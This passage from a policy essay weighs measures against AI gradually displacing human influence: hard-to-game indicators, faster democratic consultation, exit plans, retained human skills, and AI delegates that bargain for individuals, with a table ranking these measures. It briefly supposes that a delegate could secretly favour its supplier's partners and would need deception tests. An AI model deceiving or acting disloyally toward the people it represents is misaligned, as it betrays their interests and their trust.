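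Institutions can game any indicator that carries a penalty. If regulators limited the share of decisions that AI makes, firms could comply by having employees click to approve the AI's decisions. A test that times how long an institution takes to carry out a new instruction is harder to fake, because the result has to change. Indicators don't reduce the risk by themselves, but without them a government would not know which of the more expensive measures it needed.

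### Faster decisions, and a way back

Kulveit and colleagues want democratic processes that are faster, more representative and more robust. Taiwan provides a precedent. In March 2024 its digital ministry sent text messages about fraudulent online advertisements to 200,000 people chosen at random, and about 450 of those who volunteered discussed remedies in small online groups. Parliament passed a law against the fraud in July. The participants could only advise, and almost everyone agreed about the problem, so the case shows that consultation can be quick but not that it can overcome powerful opposition.

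If a country could change its laws within a week of a campaign, people would also be voting when AI persuasion was strongest, since its effect mostly wore off within months in Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments. One compromise would be to put questions to voters quickly but require a second vote several months later before any change that is hard to undo.

Institutions also need to be able to stop using a system that no longer serves people. Since January 2025, EU law has required banks and insurers to have exit plans for outside technology suppliers that support their critical functions. The insurer would need a plan to stop using its claims software without leaving 800 claims a day unpaid. But a plan to switch to another supplier's software would satisfy the rule, even if the insurer no longer employed anyone who could judge a claim.

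Keeping people in practice costs more. The US Naval Academy had dropped lessons in navigation by the stars when GPS made them seem unnecessary, but brought them back in 2015 because officers feared an enemy might disable the satellites. An armed force will pay for skills it hopes never to use, but a furniture company under pressure from its competitors probably won't unless a regulator makes the whole industry do it.

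### AI that bargains for individuals

Kulveit and colleagues also propose AI delegates that faithfully represent a person's interests and are fast enough to keep up with the systems displacing people. Suppose each of the nine hundred applicants for thirty seasonal jobs had one. The delegates could ask the company why it had rejected their applicants, compare the answers and notice that it had turned away everybody over fifty, a pattern no single applicant could have seen. They could file one well-documented complaint by the evening, without anyone having to organise a meeting.

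Present systems could carry out that chain of short tasks if somebody designed the procedure. Representing people through a long conflict in which the other side changes its tactics is harder. A delegate for the company's former buyers might have to decide whether to accept a poor offer now or hold out for a better law in two years, which requires planning that is still difficult for language models.

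Experiments in which AI agents do simple bargaining for people already give reason for caution. In *The Automated but Risky Game* (2025), Zhu and colleagues had language models negotiate prices for buyers and sellers, and found that people with weaker models got worse deals. If better agents cost more, they could widen the gap between rich and poor customers. Microsoft's *Magentic Marketplace* (2025) found that AI agents shopping in a simulated market strongly favoured the first offer they received, so sellers gained far more from answering fast than from offering better quality.

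Using a delegate also means handing decisions to another AI system. A woman who accepts every deal her delegate recommends oversees her own affairs about as closely as the insurer's reviewer oversees its claims. The company that supplies the delegate could favour its partners, as an adviser on commission does, so the law would have to give delegates a duty of loyalty to their users, like the one lawyers owe their clients. Checking whether delegates honoured that duty would require better alignment and tests for deception.

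### Which measures could start first

The table ranks the measures by how much agreement between countries they need, from least to most. AI delegates come last because they depend most on AI that plans well. The ranking is a judgement based on how each measure works, since nobody has tried most of them for this purpose.

| Measure | Agreement between countries | Dependence on AI that plans well |
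|---|---|---|
| **Indicators of human influence** | None | None |
| **Faster democratic processes** | None | None |
| **Refusing AI systems legal personhood** | Little | None, but it matters more if AI plans well |
| **Trading halts** | Little, where one platform sees every trade | None |
| **Exit plans and trained staff** | Some, because of the cost | None |
| **Review that passes a test** | Some, because of the cost | None, but review becomes harder if AI plans well |
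| **Public or personal stakes in AI** | Some, more for countries without AI companies | None, but they matter more if AI plans well |
| **Taxes on AI income** | Much | None, but they matter more if AI plans well |
| **Charge on delegation** | Much | None |
| **Slowing developers** | Much, unless ChinaTalk's estimate is right | None, but it achieves more if new models would plan well |
| **AI delegates** | Little | Little for simple bargains, much for long conflicts |

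A single country, or even a state such as California, could adopt the first four measures without losing much business to its neighbours. These measures help people notice a loss of influence and preserve some ways to reverse it, but except for trading halts they do little to reduce the competitive pressure that causes it. The measures aimed at that pressure need other countries to join.

The order also affects when each measure is worth taking. If language models never plan well, firms and governments will still need many people, so a large public stake in AI can wait, but tests of human review are needed now. If models do learn to plan well, taxes and stakes will become urgent at about the time the companies that would have to pay are gaining influence over the governments that would impose them. It would be easier to write the tax law or set up the fund while AI companies still provide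 only a small part of public revenue, even if the first payments were tiny.
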